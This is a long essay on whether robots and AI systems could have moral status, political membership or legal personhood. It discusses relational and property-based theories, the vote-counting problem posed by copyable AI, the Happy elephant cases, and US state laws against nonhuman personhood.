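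Barrow raises a more everyday problem. A family loves its Jibo robot, and a visitor with no attachment to it starts hitting it. If the robot's status comes from its relationship with the family, the visitor has no reason to stop except the family's feelings. Müller's derived status leads to the same answer without giving the robot any standing for its own sake.

### Whether the properties come back

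Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist, argues that relationalism is itself a properties view, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. Engineers give social robots eyes, voices and responsive movements because these features make people bond with the robots. Relationalism has trouble with cases like Paro, a robotic seal. If only actual relationships count, someone who has grown fond of one Paro has duties to that one but none to the identical seal on the next shelf. If a possible relationship is enough, every Paro counts, but it counts because of the features that make people likely to bond with it.

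Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they meant to change the role of properties, not to abolish them. In their view, properties matter as they appear to us within a relationship, and people project them onto others after the relationship has begun. They also reverse Sætra's charge, arguing that the properties view is relationalism in disguise because its supporters mistake the effects of social life for its causes.

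Social relations do sometimes shape which properties people see in others. Slaveholders had an interest in believing that the people they enslaved could not reason or feel as they did, and they claimed to find evidence for this afterwards. But we call this a rationalisation because the beliefs were false, and the way to show that they were false is to look at what the enslaved people could in fact think and feel. If people had only the properties that social life projects onto them, the slaveholders' view would be no less accurate than anyone else's.

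Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also borrow Kant's idea that we have access only to how a thing appears to us, never to the thing in itself. Even if this is right, it gives no reason to favour relationships over properties, because we know relationships only through appearances too. Later appearances can also correct earlier ones, as when the woman in the burning house finds the radio.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that people don't usually start by listing someone's neutral features and then work out how to treat her, which seems about right. He still thinks that her mental properties help to determine which treatment is appropriate. Evidence about public opinion doesn't decide the issue. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel 2022) summarises a survey by Maartje de Graaf and colleagues in which people's support for robot rights depended largely on the capacities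 they believed robots had or would have. These people seem to be reasoning from properties, but people who already like robots may also credit them with more capacities, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would predict.

### Who is doing the relating

Sætra thinks that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, who want to stop ethics from centring on humans, centre it on humans in a new way. He distinguishes ethical anthropocentrism, on which only or mainly humans matter, from axiological anthropocentrism, on which other things may matter too, but only because humans value them. He argues that relational theorists avoid the first but adopt the second, since on their view a robot gains standing from how people perceive and treat it, regardless of what happens inside it. Sætra finds this a strangely one-sided idea of a relationship, and contrasts it with the ethics of care, where mutuality is fundamental. The relational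 view also gives standing to a child's security blanket and to the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*.

Barrow similarly objects that Gunkel criticises older theories for making humans "both judge and jury" over who qualifies as a person, yet humans still decide in Gunkel's own theory, one case at a time. Barrow notes that Coeckelbergh has raised the same objection to Gunkel.

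Humans judge by every moral theory they use, so reliance on human judges cannot be a special fault of relationalism. A biologist who studies whether fish feel pain is human, but the fish's pain doesn't depend on her verdict. Sætra's version of the objection is better, because on the relational view the human response gives the other its standing and doesn't just help us discover it. He adds that this might be acceptable if relational theorists admitted it, since a view centred on human values need not be chauvinist. They would then have to give up the claim that other beings' moral importance no longer depends on us.

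### Machines as part of human life

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Jelle van Dijk, who studies design, also begin from relationships but reach the opposite conclusion about robots. In *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, they treat human beings as living systems that exist in relation to others, and reject the picture of a person as an information-processing machine. Birhane and van Dijk (2020) therefore argue in *Robot Rights?* that robots are not the kind of being to which anyone could grant or refuse rights. On their account, a robot is something people make and use, and it belongs to human practices as a tool or a medium does. Van Dijk and colleagues describe machines as elements within our way of being that in turn shape what we do, so that asking whether to liberate a robot makes no more sense than asking whether to liberate a road.

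In a 2024 paper with the law professor Frank Pasquale, they add an ethical and a legal argument. The ethical argument is that AI systems already harm people, most of all the marginalised, so the urgent task is to limit machines. The legal argument is that robot rights should be compared with corporate rights, which in their view have mainly helped capital weaken the rights of workers, consumers and voters. They fear that companies would use robot rights to escape responsibility for surveillance and environmental damage.

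The legal argument seems to conflict with the metaphysical one, because if nobody could grant a machine rights, there would be no danger of a legislature doing so. Presumably they mean that machines cannot have *moral* rights, and that legal rights for machines would be a harmful pretence. The metaphysical claim is then plausible for present-day robots but hard to extend to every possible machine, since designing and making something for human purposes doesn't settle whether it has experiences. Müller is equally sure that today's robots have no moral status, but thinks that robots should get it if they ever meet the criteria.

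Birhane and van Dijk also explain why people treat some objects well. Someone may love her espresso machine, but on their account her care acknowledges the labour and creativity of the people who made it. Barrow offers a relationist's answer, that the soldiers cared about Boomer because of what they had been through with it, and that other robots of the same model, with the same makers, got no medals. He is surely right that this attachment explains why the soldiers mourned, but it leaves open whether they owed Boomer a funeral.

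Some writers believe that taking robot rights seriously can help oppressed people, because it exposes the assumptions Western thinkers have used to decide who counts. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh similarly describe their approach as a mirror in which humans can examine how they treat others. Birhane and van Dijk regard these debates as at best "First World philosophical musings", remote from what technology is doing to people. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes the milder argument that even some relational theories can draw attention away from human victims, but that inquiry into machine status may continue. Sætra rejects the idea that all ethicists must work on whichever problem the critics rank highest. He has a good case about research, but a legislature with limited time does have to rank its problems.

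### What follows from not knowing other minds

Relational theorists have good reason to say that we cannot observe another being's experience, and Müller agrees that science has no proper test for consciousness. But concluding from this that consciousness cannot ground moral status requires a further premise, that whatever grounds moral status must be something we can check.

A jury often cannot be certain whether the accused committed the crime, so the law has rules about evidence and the burden of proof. Guilt still depends on what the accused did, not on how the jury relates to them. Similarly, doubt about a robot's mind is a reason to think hard about which mistakes would be worse and what evidence to demand, but it doesn't change what we are uncertain about.

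The appeal to uncertainty even seems to depend on the properties view. We worry about switching off a machine that might be conscious because we think its consciousness would matter. If a being's inner life made no difference to its status, we would have no reason to worry about not knowing whether it had one.

Researchers investigate whether fish feel pain by combining evidence from behaviour and anatomy, and Müller thinks they could study machines in a similar way. Such research weakens a relational theorist's possible reply that a ground we can never detect is useless in practice and that people have to go by appearances. Appearances are part of the evidence, but they are less reliable when a manufacturer has designed them to win our affection. The difficulty of knowing other minds therefore supports caution. Müller would limit that caution, since we can't be absolutely certain that trees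 lack sentience either, and he doesn't think we should therefore treat them as sentient.

### What a relationship can add

Relationships do better at explaining who owes what to whom. The environmental philosopher Clare Palmer, whom Sætra contrasts with the theorists of robot rights, holds that actual interactions create responsibilities. A hungry wolf and a hungry dog may suffer equally, but the people who took in the dog owe a meal to the dog and not to the wolf. Both animals can be wronged because they can suffer, but the dog's history with its owners also gives it a claim on them in particular.

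Relationships can likewise identify which country owes membership to the nurse or the refugee, which their dignity alone could not do. A country that helped to make someone homeless, for example, may owe her more than other countries do. Here the relationship directs an existing general claim towards particular people, who can then no longer say that it is somebody else's responsibility. It doesn't have to create moral status. A relationship could do the same for Boomer only if Boomer already had such a claim.

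## Political equality and membership as a commitment

In 1917 a British woman could own a house, sue her tenants and pay taxes, but she could not vote for the Parliament that set those taxes. She was a person in law but had little political standing. The following year Parliament gave the vote to women over thirty who met a further condition, such as being a householder, being married to one or holding a degree, while men only had to be twenty-one.

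Her relationship with Britain explains why she belonged to the British political community rather than another, but not why she should have had the same say in it as her brother. A defender of the properties view would look for a property the two shared. Others think that members of a community owe each other equality because they have committed themselves to it, and that they don't need to find a shared property first.

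### An examination that someone can always fail

In the book *Unconditional Equals*, Phillips (2021) argues for treating equality as a commitment. Phillips thinks that any property offered as the basis of human equality becomes a test of who counts as an equal. If people are equals because they are rational, anyone who wants to exclude a group can say that its members are not rational enough.

Her evidence is mostly historical. In French West and Equatorial Africa, colonial subjects could apply for full citizenship if they spoke and wrote French, earned enough and showed high moral standards, but very few succeeded. Some Southern states made African Americans take literacy tests before they could vote, until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. More recently, the philosopher Jason Brennan has suggested that democracies might benefit from an exam for voters, although he accepts that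 it would at first leave black and poor people underrepresented.

Phillips thinks that larger social and economic forces produce inequality, and she doesn't blame philosophers for racism or sexism. But she thinks the search for a basis for equality makes exclusions easier to defend and easier to miss. Bernard Williams's well-known 1962 essay on equality, for example, discussed what all "men" have in common and never mentioned women.

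She proposes that equality is a commitment people make to treat all human beings as equals, and a claim they make on anyone who refuses to treat them that way. She takes from Arendt the idea that people produce equality by organising, but extends it to every human being, whereas Arendt's guarantee of equality covered only fellow members. She also thinks the commitment is empty without material resources. In an interview with The Political Quarterly, she said that by withdrawing its pandemic increase in benefits, the British government had shown that some people matter and others don't.

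Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a speech in 1852 that Phillips treats as a model. He refused to argue that slaves were men, saying he had "better employment" for his time and strength. Phillips thinks that offering a proof would have conceded that there was room for doubt. She doesn't object to pointing out similarities to change someone's mind, and it may help to remind a racist that other people love their families too. But she doesn't want equality to depend on such similarities, because then it wouldn't cover someone who didn't love her family.

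### Points inside a circle

Any property that could plausibly be the basis of equality is one that human beings have to different degrees. If rationality gives people their status, for example, and some people are more rational than others, it seems to follow that they are unequal. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls this the variations objection.

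The best-known reply is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), which treats the capacity for moral personality as a "range property". Whether something has a range property depends on a quantity that varies, but the property itself doesn't come in degrees. For example, a point at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and a point 0.9 from the centre are equally inside the circle. Rawls takes the capacity for moral personality to be the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. On his view, some people have a finer sense of justice than others, but everyone who reaches the minimum is entitled to equal justice.

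The circle also shows what critics dislike about this answer. Suppose another point lies just outside, 1.1 from the centre in the same direction as the point at 0.9. These two points are only 0.2 apart, yet the range property groups the point at 0.9 with the centre, which is 0.9 away from it. This is harmless in geometry, but if votes depend on it, someone has to explain why a small difference across the boundary matters when a far larger difference inside it doesn't. The philosopher Richard Arneson says that either the trait will turn out not to matter or differences in how much of it people have will matter too.

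In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Carter (2011) argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque": we should pay attention to how they act, but not measure the abilities behind their actions. A polling official respects a voter in this way when he asks for her name and address, but would not if he gave her Brennan's exam. People inside the circle may differ in ability, but the state should not grade those differences. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) adds that societies construct people's status and ought to make it depend on the range property alone. He still holds that only an empirical property can ground equal status.

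Phillips approves of Carter's reluctance to look inside people, and asks why he doesn't give up the search for a common property altogether. Carter could reply that opacity is a way of respecting agents, so it isn't owed to things that lack agency. His account therefore has to begin with a judgment that someone has reached the minimum level of agency. In doubtful cases, that judgment requires looking inside the person, and these are the cases where people are most likely to exclude each other.

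In *One Another's Equals*, Waldron bases equality on a combination of reason, moral agency, personal autonomy and the capacity to love. He thinks these so far exceed anything found in other animals that the differences among humans look small by comparison. He says we can admire one person's judgment more than another's but should keep returning to their equality, a movement he calls "scintillation". Commonweal's review notes that this approach makes it hard to include profoundly disabled people. Waldron includes them because of a potential they have tragically been unable to fulfil, which raises the usual difficulties with appealing to potential in response to the argument from marginal cases.

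The philosopher Rekha Nath tests Waldron's answer with the case of a family whose severely disabled daughter sleeps beside the dogs, in a safe and otherwise satisfactory place, while her siblings have a bedroom. Nath thinks the arrangement wrongs the daughter because she is a human being, born to human parents and living among people who have norms about what it is to treat someone as human. What she might have been in other circumstances is irrelevant. Nath's account explains the insult better than Waldron's does, but it relies on the community having good norms. If a community's norm were to put disabled children with the dogs, her account would not explain why this wrongs them.

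### Whether the commitment needs a reason

In 1947 the philosopher Margaret MacDonald wrote that asserting that all men are of equal worth is choosing a side, not stating a fact. Waldron and others call this "decisionism", and object that if nothing about people supports the decision, we might just as well have decided the opposite. Phillips replies that people reach the commitment through experience and inspiring examples, and have fought over it politically for centuries, so it is not a whim.

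That is a good answer to why anyone should make such a commitment, but the choice of whom to include also needs a reason. A town's residents may have excellent reasons to set up a mutual insurance scheme, but if they leave out the families on one street, they still owe those families an explanation.

Phillips limits equality to human beings and says that it makes no sense outside the notion of the human. She thinks common sense is enough to tell who is human. Someone who is born to human parents, lives in a human community and takes part in human relationships is a human being. If tests showed that some of these people had a large share of Neanderthal DNA, we would revise our idea of what a human being is and keep treating them as human. She adds that slaveholders always knew they were abusing human beings.

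This last point helps to explain why Douglass did not need an argument. His audience already believed that slaves were human, so he only had to show how badly the audience's conduct fit that belief. His method would not work for pigs or machines, because people honestly disagree about whether to include them, and anyone told that the commitment excludes them can reasonably ask why.

Phillips admits that a tension in her view still worries her, because she draws a line around humanity but refuses to say what is special about it. If the line is biological, membership depends on a property after all, though one that all humans have equally. If it is social, an animal or a robot raised in a family may partly qualify.

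She could defend the human boundary as a safeguard. Officials can easily check whether someone is human and can't easily manipulate the answer, so a rule that includes every human being without any test protects the people whom tests have excluded in the past. This is a respectable reason to include every human being, and it makes the commitment less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify never including anyone else.

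### Who belongs to the people that decides

Even if all human beings are equals, not all of them can vote in Portuguese elections. A commitment among the members of a political community doesn't determine who the members are, and they can't decide this by voting unless they already know who may vote. Democratic theorists have therefore looked for principles of membership that don't depend on an earlier vote.

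| Principle | Who should have a say | The nurse working abroad | An awkward case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected interests | Everyone whose interests the decision affects | Has a say where she lives, on matters such as wages and rents | Foreigners whom the country's pollution harms |
| Subjection | Everyone subject to the law | Has a say while she lives there | Tourists, who obey the law for a week |
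| Social membership | Everyone who has made a life in the society | Has a say after some years | Recent arrivals, who must obey laws they cannot influence |

The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks the affected-interests principle should count everyone who might be affected by any decision that might be taken, which means giving practically everyone in the world a say in everything. A narrower version would count only the people whom the actual decision affects, but nobody knows who they are until after the decision.

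Supporters of the subjection principle start from the power a state claims over people. Arash Abizadeh argues that a state owes a say to those it coerces, because coercion invades their autonomy. Those people can be outside the country. A border guard coerces the refugee he turns back, so on Abizadeh's view the refugee has a claim to help decide the border law. Other versions of the principle include only people with a legal duty to obey, or only those over whom the law claims legitimate authority.

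Social membership fits ordinary citizenship best, since people who have lived in a place for years usually depend on its institutions and help sustain them. But a town may also depend on a bridge that has stood there for centuries. To explain why the bridge isn't a member, we have to point to something about the bridge itself, perhaps that it has no interests or cannot take part in anything.

### Pigs and wild boar

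In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens because they are members of human society. They begin with basic rights to life and liberty for every sentient animal, which is a version of the properties view. They then make political status depend on an animal's relationship to that society. Human beings brought domesticated animals into their communities and bred them to live there, and most now have nowhere else to go. A society that brings in permanent residents, uses their labour and refuses them membership treats them as a caste.

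A wild boar and a domestic pig have much the same capacities, but on this account only the pig is our fellow citizen. The boar belongs to a community of its own, which humans should treat somewhat as they would a foreign nation. City pigeons, which live among us but have not joined our cooperative arrangements, have a right to stay without full citizenship.

As Phillips summarises the proposal, citizenship would give domesticated animals rights of membership, representation and participation, and humans would represent them much as they represent young children or some cognitively disabled people. People who know a cow, for example, can tell a good deal about what she wants from where she goes and what she avoids, and a representative could report this to officials planning a road through her pasture.

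Phillips objects that Donaldson and Kymlicka rely on gradations of ability. They point out that some animals surpass some humans in self-control or reflection, and she thinks this revives the ranking that equality was supposed to end. This is a fair criticism of that comparison, but their membership argument does not need the comparison, since the pig and the boar differ in history, not ability. Phillips also accepts that children and adults can have different rights and still be equals. If so, a pig's permanent inability to vote is not enough to exclude it from equal membership.

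*Zoopolis* still relies on sentience to explain why the pig is a candidate for membership and an apple tree is not, although people have bred both to depend on humans. The relationship then determines which political community the pig belongs to.

### Whether an AI system could qualify

Political theorists have applied the affected-interests and subjection principles to AI systems and concluded that, under either principle, relationships alone cannot determine who should have a vote. Both principles also require a claim about what the candidate is like. The theorists define a political patient as an entity whose own interests deserve political concern, and a political agent as one that can act politically or make political judgments.

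Laws affect the interests of existing AI systems, at least in a thin sense, and this is the relationship that the affected-interests principle requires. A system organised to reach a goal can do better or worse at reaching it, and laws that regulate its use affect how well it does. But viruses and trees also have interests of this kind, and hardly anyone thinks a virus should have the vote, so supporters of the principle must say which interests count.

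Kim Angell, a political theorist, would count only the interest in leading an autonomous life. An AI system that could form, revise and pursue its own plans might one day qualify, but young children would not. The theorists who examined AI reject this restriction because it would mean that children's interests don't matter politically, not just that children can't vote. They prefer to count the interests of any conscious being, which includes children and many animals but, in their view, not present-day AI. This makes the principle depend on an intrinsic property, so applying it to a machine requires knowing whether the machine is conscious.

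Who should have a vote under the subjection principle depends on what it means to be subject to a law. If it means only that the law assigns someone duties, every legal person is subject to it. A legislature could then create voters by registering machines or companies, and an existing AI system could qualify as soon as the law made it a legal person.

A stricter version requires only a functional capacity, the ability to comply. In 2017 Henry Prakken studied whether self-driving cars could obey Dutch traffic law, and found that compliance would be difficult because the rules conflict, use vague terms and leave room for interpretation. AI systems have become much better at interpreting text since then, so his result is weak evidence about what they can do now.

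The strictest version applies to those who can recognise the law's authority. A person can refrain from murder because she regards the law against it as binding, but avoid jumping off tall buildings only to save her life, even though the two patterns of behaviour look similar from outside. On this version, an AI system would need to judge whether the law was legitimate, not just predict the consequences of disobeying it. The theorists doubt that any system will ever qualify. Others think a system that performed all the functions of moral judgment would be a moral agent in the relevant sense, so it is unclear whether this condition is a functional capacity or something more.

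A future machine might suffer but be unable to make political judgments, or it might judge laws shrewdly even though nothing is good or bad for it. The theorists conclude that a plausible principle must require both agency and patiency, because only an agent can use a vote and only a being with interests has a stake in being free. This seems right for voting but too strict for political standing as a whole. Infants and cows cannot use a vote, but they can have their interests represented, and a machine that suffered could too.

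### One system, a thousand votes

An AI system that met all these conditions would still pose a problem that no human voter does, because someone could copy it. In Schwitzgebel's case of a being that divides, neither separate votes nor a shared vote works well, and the difficulty grows quickly as the number of copies increases.

Suppose all 10,000 people in a town vote on whether to allow a new data centre, with 5,200 against and 4,800 in favour. One AI system voting in favour would not change the result. If a thousand copies of it voted in favour, the proposal would pass by 5,800 to 5,200, although no human being had changed her mind. Even 401 copies would be enough. Running them for the month of the election would cost $4,010, at the $10 a month per copy in Schwitzgebel's example.

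The town could instead give all thousand copies one vote between them. This removes the incentive to copy, but each copy then has a thousandth of the influence of a human voter. Suppose that after ten years of separate lives, 600 copies favour the data centre and 400 oppose it. If the majority decides how to cast their shared vote, the 600 together have the influence of one human voter and the 400 have none.

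A waiting period would help a little. Human families also add voters, but a child must usually wait eighteen years and may then vote against her parents. If a hundred AI systems doubled in number every year, they would number 12,800 after seven years and outnumber the town's human voters. If each copy had to wait eighteen years to vote, this majority would be delayed until the twenty-fifth year, assuming the human population stayed the same.

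The town might also reserve a fixed block of 1,000 votes for AI systems, however many there were. If there were 1,000 systems, each would have one vote. If one of them then became a thousand copies, each of the 1,999 systems would have about half a vote, and the copies would control just over half the block. This rule protects the human voters but not the other AI systems, and it gives up equality between humans and machines.

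None of the membership principles settles which rule to use for counting copies. To include everyone affected, we have to know whether a thousand copies are a thousand subjects with interests or one subject running in a thousand places, which depends on the systems themselves, and perhaps on their consciousness. Under the subjection principle, officials could settle the question by legally registering the copies as one person or as many, but they would then be setting the size of the electorate that is supposed to choose them. Social membership seems to exclude a copy made this morning, since it hasn't lived among anyone. But if the copy has all the original's memories, it will remember living among the original's neighbours for years, and they may find it hard to say why only the original belongs.

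Phillips's human boundary would avoid the problem by giving no AI system a vote. A community that wanted to admit some AI systems could do so on the condition that they were never copied. Each could then have one vote, and no one would have to decide when two copies become two members. But this condition would resemble a permanent ban on having children, which a democracy could not impose on one group of its human citizens and still call them equals.

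## What courts, legislatures and the public go by

American judges have repeatedly had to decide whether an elephant or a chimpanzee is a legal person, and legislators in several states have considered whether an AI system could be one. Their reasons show what people rely on when they grant or refuse standing. Judges and legislators can be wrong, so these reasons don't establish what justifies standing, but we can use them to check whether a theory describes existing practice or would require changing it.

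### Happy the elephant

In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaigning organisation, went to court on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about four decades. It asked for a writ of habeas corpus, a common-law order that makes a jailer justify holding someone, and it wanted the zoo to send her to a sanctuary. It argued that Happy had a right to liberty because elephants are self-aware and autonomous, which is a plain version of the properties view. It did not claim that the zoo was cruel to her or broke any rule on elephant care.

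In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals ruled five to two against Happy, an elephant. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote the majority opinion, and Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented (Dhanis and Nerozzi, Fox News, 2022). The case is a good test of whether courts go by inner nature, because the judges accepted nearly all the expert evidence about elephants' memory, empathy and problem-solving.

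DiFiore wrote that an animal's autonomy, intelligence and emotion were "not a determinative factor", and that the writ protects human beings "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law".

She also relied on duties. Courts often connect legal personhood with the ability to bear them, and she wrote that animals can bear them "neither individually nor collectively". An infant can't bear legal duties either, but the word "collectively" seems to let the infant qualify through what other human beings can do, as in Cupp's argument about belonging to a human community. The legal personhood of companies did not help Happy's case, because companies take on duties in exchange for their rights. They also cannot use habeas corpus, since nobody can hold a company in custody.

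Much of the opinion concerns consequences. DiFiore feared that a ruling for Happy would disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and she asked what would happen to dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens. Farmers routinely confine some of these animals far more tightly than the zoo confined Happy. The potential disruption is a serious reason for a court to hesitate, but it doesn't show that Happy lacked the right. If the argument for her is sound, the more animals it covers, the worse present practice looks.

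In his dissent, Wilson thought it irrelevant whether Happy, an elephant, was a "person". Courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law treated them as property, and to help women and children who had no legal existence of their own. He would have weighed Happy's interest in liberty against the zoo's interest in keeping her. He also thought the majority had confused the ability to confer rights with the ability to hold them, since people often confer rights on animals that cannot confer any in return.

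Rivera came closer to the traditional idea of inherent rights. She argued that an autonomous being has a right to be free that needs no legislation, so a legislature may add to an animal's protections but may not take this right away. She relied on the trial judge's finding that Happy was intelligent and autonomous. DiFiore replied that Rivera had not defined autonomy, and that Wilson seemed to propose a test of intelligence that nobody would apply to human beings.

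Rivera called the majority's main reason circular, and she was at least partly right. DiFiore's sentence combines two grounds, that the writ's users are human and that the law recognises their liberty, and she never says which one the decision rests on. The first is a fact about what the users are, so if the court relied on it, it owed Happy's lawyers an explanation of why species matters when autonomy does not. The second only restates existing law, which the lawyers had asked the court to change.

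### Five elephants in Colorado

The Nonhuman Rights Project brought a similar case for Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Seven biologists gave evidence. One said that elephants without exercise, variety and company suffer chronic stress and often brain damage. The trial judge had to assume at that stage that these claims were true. He accepted that, on that assumption, a sanctuary would be better for the elephants, but he dismissed the case.

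In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court agreed with him 6–0 in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, with one justice not participating. Justice Maria Berkenkotter's opinion rests on the wording of Colorado's statute, which gives habeas corpus to "any person". She concluded that the legislature meant human beings.

The state's general definition of "person" includes companies and any "other legal entity", so it can't by itself limit the word to humans. Berkenkotter also used dictionaries, and her best argument was that the legislature would have said so plainly if it had meant to take so large a step as letting animals sue. She said the right depends on being a person, not on an "ability to pass some type of autonomous capacity test", and she left it to the legislature to extend that status.

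The Colorado justices therefore relied more on a view about who gets to decide than on one about elephants. New York's majority also told campaigners to take their case to the legislature, but its position was weaker because it conceded that courts, not legislators, define the scope of the common-law writ there. In both cases the judges added that the writ is meant to set someone free, while the campaigners wanted to move the elephants from one confinement to another.

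According to the Colorado court, no American court has ever recognised an animal as a legal person. Courts elsewhere have been more willing. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) mentions an Argentine court that declared a cougar a "subject of rights".

### Fifty-three cases about artificial persons

American law has never had a single definition of who or what counts as a person, as *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* points out. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) looked for the conditions judges use in practice to decide whether a nonhuman entity is a legal person. She searched federal and state decisions from 1809 onwards for terms such as "legal person" and "juridical entities", left out cases about fetuses, and ended up with 53 cases. She then sorted the reasons judges gave for why something was or was not a legal person into 32 conditions.

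| Condition | Share of the 53 cases |
|---|---|
| A statute makes the entity a person | 47% |
| The entity can sue and be sued | 40% |
| A statute covers the entity by implication | 15% |
| The entity resembles a natural person | 6% |
| Autonomy | 2% |

The last figure amounts to one case. Banteka found that intelligence and awareness, which scholars discuss at length in writing about AI, were almost absent from the judges' reasoning. She also found much of that reasoning circular, because judges used an entity's ability to sue to decide whether it was a legal person, when that ability normally comes from being one.

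She concludes that American case law prevents courts from making AI systems legal persons and should make legislators cautious. One of her reasons is that some courts describe an artificial person as made up of individuals, which an AI system is not. This condition appears in a quarter of the decisions from lower state courts, which is only three cases.

The study is good evidence that judges have not gone by inner nature when dealing with artificial entities. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a machine that seemed to think, because the cases concerned entities such as companies, associations and government bodies. Nobody had argued that these were conscious, so judges had no occasion to say whether consciousness would matter. If judges mostly look for a statute, the study gives legislatures little reason to hold back from making an AI a legal person, because it suggests that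 judges would accept one created by statute.

### Electronic persons in Europe

The European Parliament came closest to asking for such a law in 2017, when it suggested that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The suggestion was about liability, because courts might struggle to trace harm to a particular engineer or manufacturer if a machine made its own decisions. According to Banteka, one idea was to divide liability between the machine and the people behind it, depending on how autonomously the machine had acted.

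A large group of AI experts answered in an open letter that legal personhood for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate under any legal model. The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Its original and later arguments both concerned who should answer for harm, and neither required it to decide whether a robot had a mind.

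### Laws against new persons

In the United States, some legislators have tried to settle the matter in advance by statute. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. Liebman, who teaches animal law and opposes these statutes, reconstructed the debates over them from hearing recordings.

The first draft of Representative Tammy Nichols's bill denied personhood to AI, the environment, "animals" and "inanimate objects". But human beings are animals, and a company is arguably an inanimate object. Six days after the first hearing, she returned with a new version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho already recognised. The House passed it 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

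Nichols told the committee that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for animals or machines, and called her bill "proactive". She said that giving them equal rights would devalue people's rights, and that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it worried about personhood for farm animals. Her example involving machines was a planned Texas brothel whose robots were supposedly about to receive workers' rights. Liebman describes the sponsors' examples as apocryphal. In the Senate, James Patrick said that his tractor and his car "don't count", although he loved them.

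Senator Michelle Stennett asked how Idaho could recognise companies as persons but deny personhood to everything else that wasn't human. Nichols answered only that the bill would not affect companies. Nichols could have given a better answer, that companies serve human purposes and personhood for animals would not. But that would have made usefulness the test for personhood, and Nichols had been arguing that human rights were special.

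Utah followed in 2024, by 58 votes to 11 in the House and 19 to 6 in the Senate. Its list is longer and includes weather and astronomical objects. The statute forbids any "governmental entity", including a court, from granting or recognising legal personhood for anything on the list. It therefore rules out describing a new legal person either as something the law has created or as something it has discovered.

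Walt Brooks, the Utah sponsor, told senators that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". One of his constituents called it a guardrail for human uniqueness. Another legislator worried about complications such as guardianship if animals had the rights of a person. Senator Michael Kennedy asked how anyone could give a cow a driving licence or a vote. His question is about functional capacities, but a baby can't drive or vote either, and Utah treats babies as persons.

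In the speeches that Liebman quotes, legislators mostly appealed to the special place of human beings and to the interests of industries that use animals and land. They said little about what AI systems or animals are like inside. Liebman concludes that personhood has no stable meaning in law, and that people use it to fight out political and moral disagreements.

He also argues that the statutes conflict with the leading theories of legal personhood. Brooks's description does conflict with them, since lawyers have treated companies as persons for centuries and Utah still does, but it is less clear that the statutes themselves do. If a legislature can make anything a person, as many lawyers believe, it can also decide not to make certain things persons. On the creation view, Utah had the power to pass its law, whether or not the law was a good one.

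Judges have told campaigners for animals to go to the legislature, but two legislatures have now passed statutes instructing judges to reject their claims. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project sued Utah, arguing among other things that its statute violates the separation of powers. Liebman thinks judges should stop deferring to legislators on common-law questions.

(Similar bills have ended up in odd places. In 2023 a bill in North Dakota would have denied personhood to AI, animals and the environment, and to corporations and government bodies too. Legislators replaced it with an ordinary definition of "person".)

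### Declaring that machines are not conscious

Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further than the laws in Idaho and Utah. In the wording Ehrett quotes, a single sentence denies AI systems legal personhood and forbids anyone to regard them as conscious or self-aware.

A legislature can decide who is a legal person in Ohio, but it can't decide whether a machine is conscious. At most it can tell courts and officials to proceed as if no machine were. The drafters presumably included this sentence's denial of machine consciousness because they thought evidence of consciousness would give someone a reason to ask for personhood. If so, they share an important assumption with people who favour rights for conscious machines, but have tried to make sure that nobody can use it in court.

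Other opponents of AI personhood focus more on liability. Ehrett recommends that legislators treat AI as a tool operated by humans and confirm that ordinary product liability law applies to it. A manufacturer would then be liable for a defective AI system roughly as it is for a defective ladder. Where a system acts too independently for that comparison, he suggests that courts borrow from cases about animals, which would include Happy's. A court could then accept that a machine was intelligent and autonomous and still hold that this did not affect its legal status.

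### Delaware's company for AI agents

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering a new legal entity called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. In July 2025, a resolution asked the state's AI Commission to draft a law for testing AI agents in corporate governance (Delaware News, 2025). The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create the AIC and a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which some of the usual rules are relaxed. AI agents would oversee whole business operations within an AIC, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026).

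Legislators will probably not introduce the bill until 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house to pass.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* explains that an AIC could hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name, all at the direction of an AI agent. The legal person would be the company, not the agent that runs it, so someone could support the plan while believing that no AI system should ever be a person. But the distinction may not matter much to the company's customers if no human makes its decisions.

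John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argued for the plan in *Fortune*. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a legal form would make an autonomous system "legible to law" and create a defined target for responsibility and damages. This argument is based on usefulness and requires no view about whether the agent is conscious. There is also a commercial motive. When the resolution passed, Patibanda-Sanchez invited AI companies building something "game-changing" to come to Delaware.

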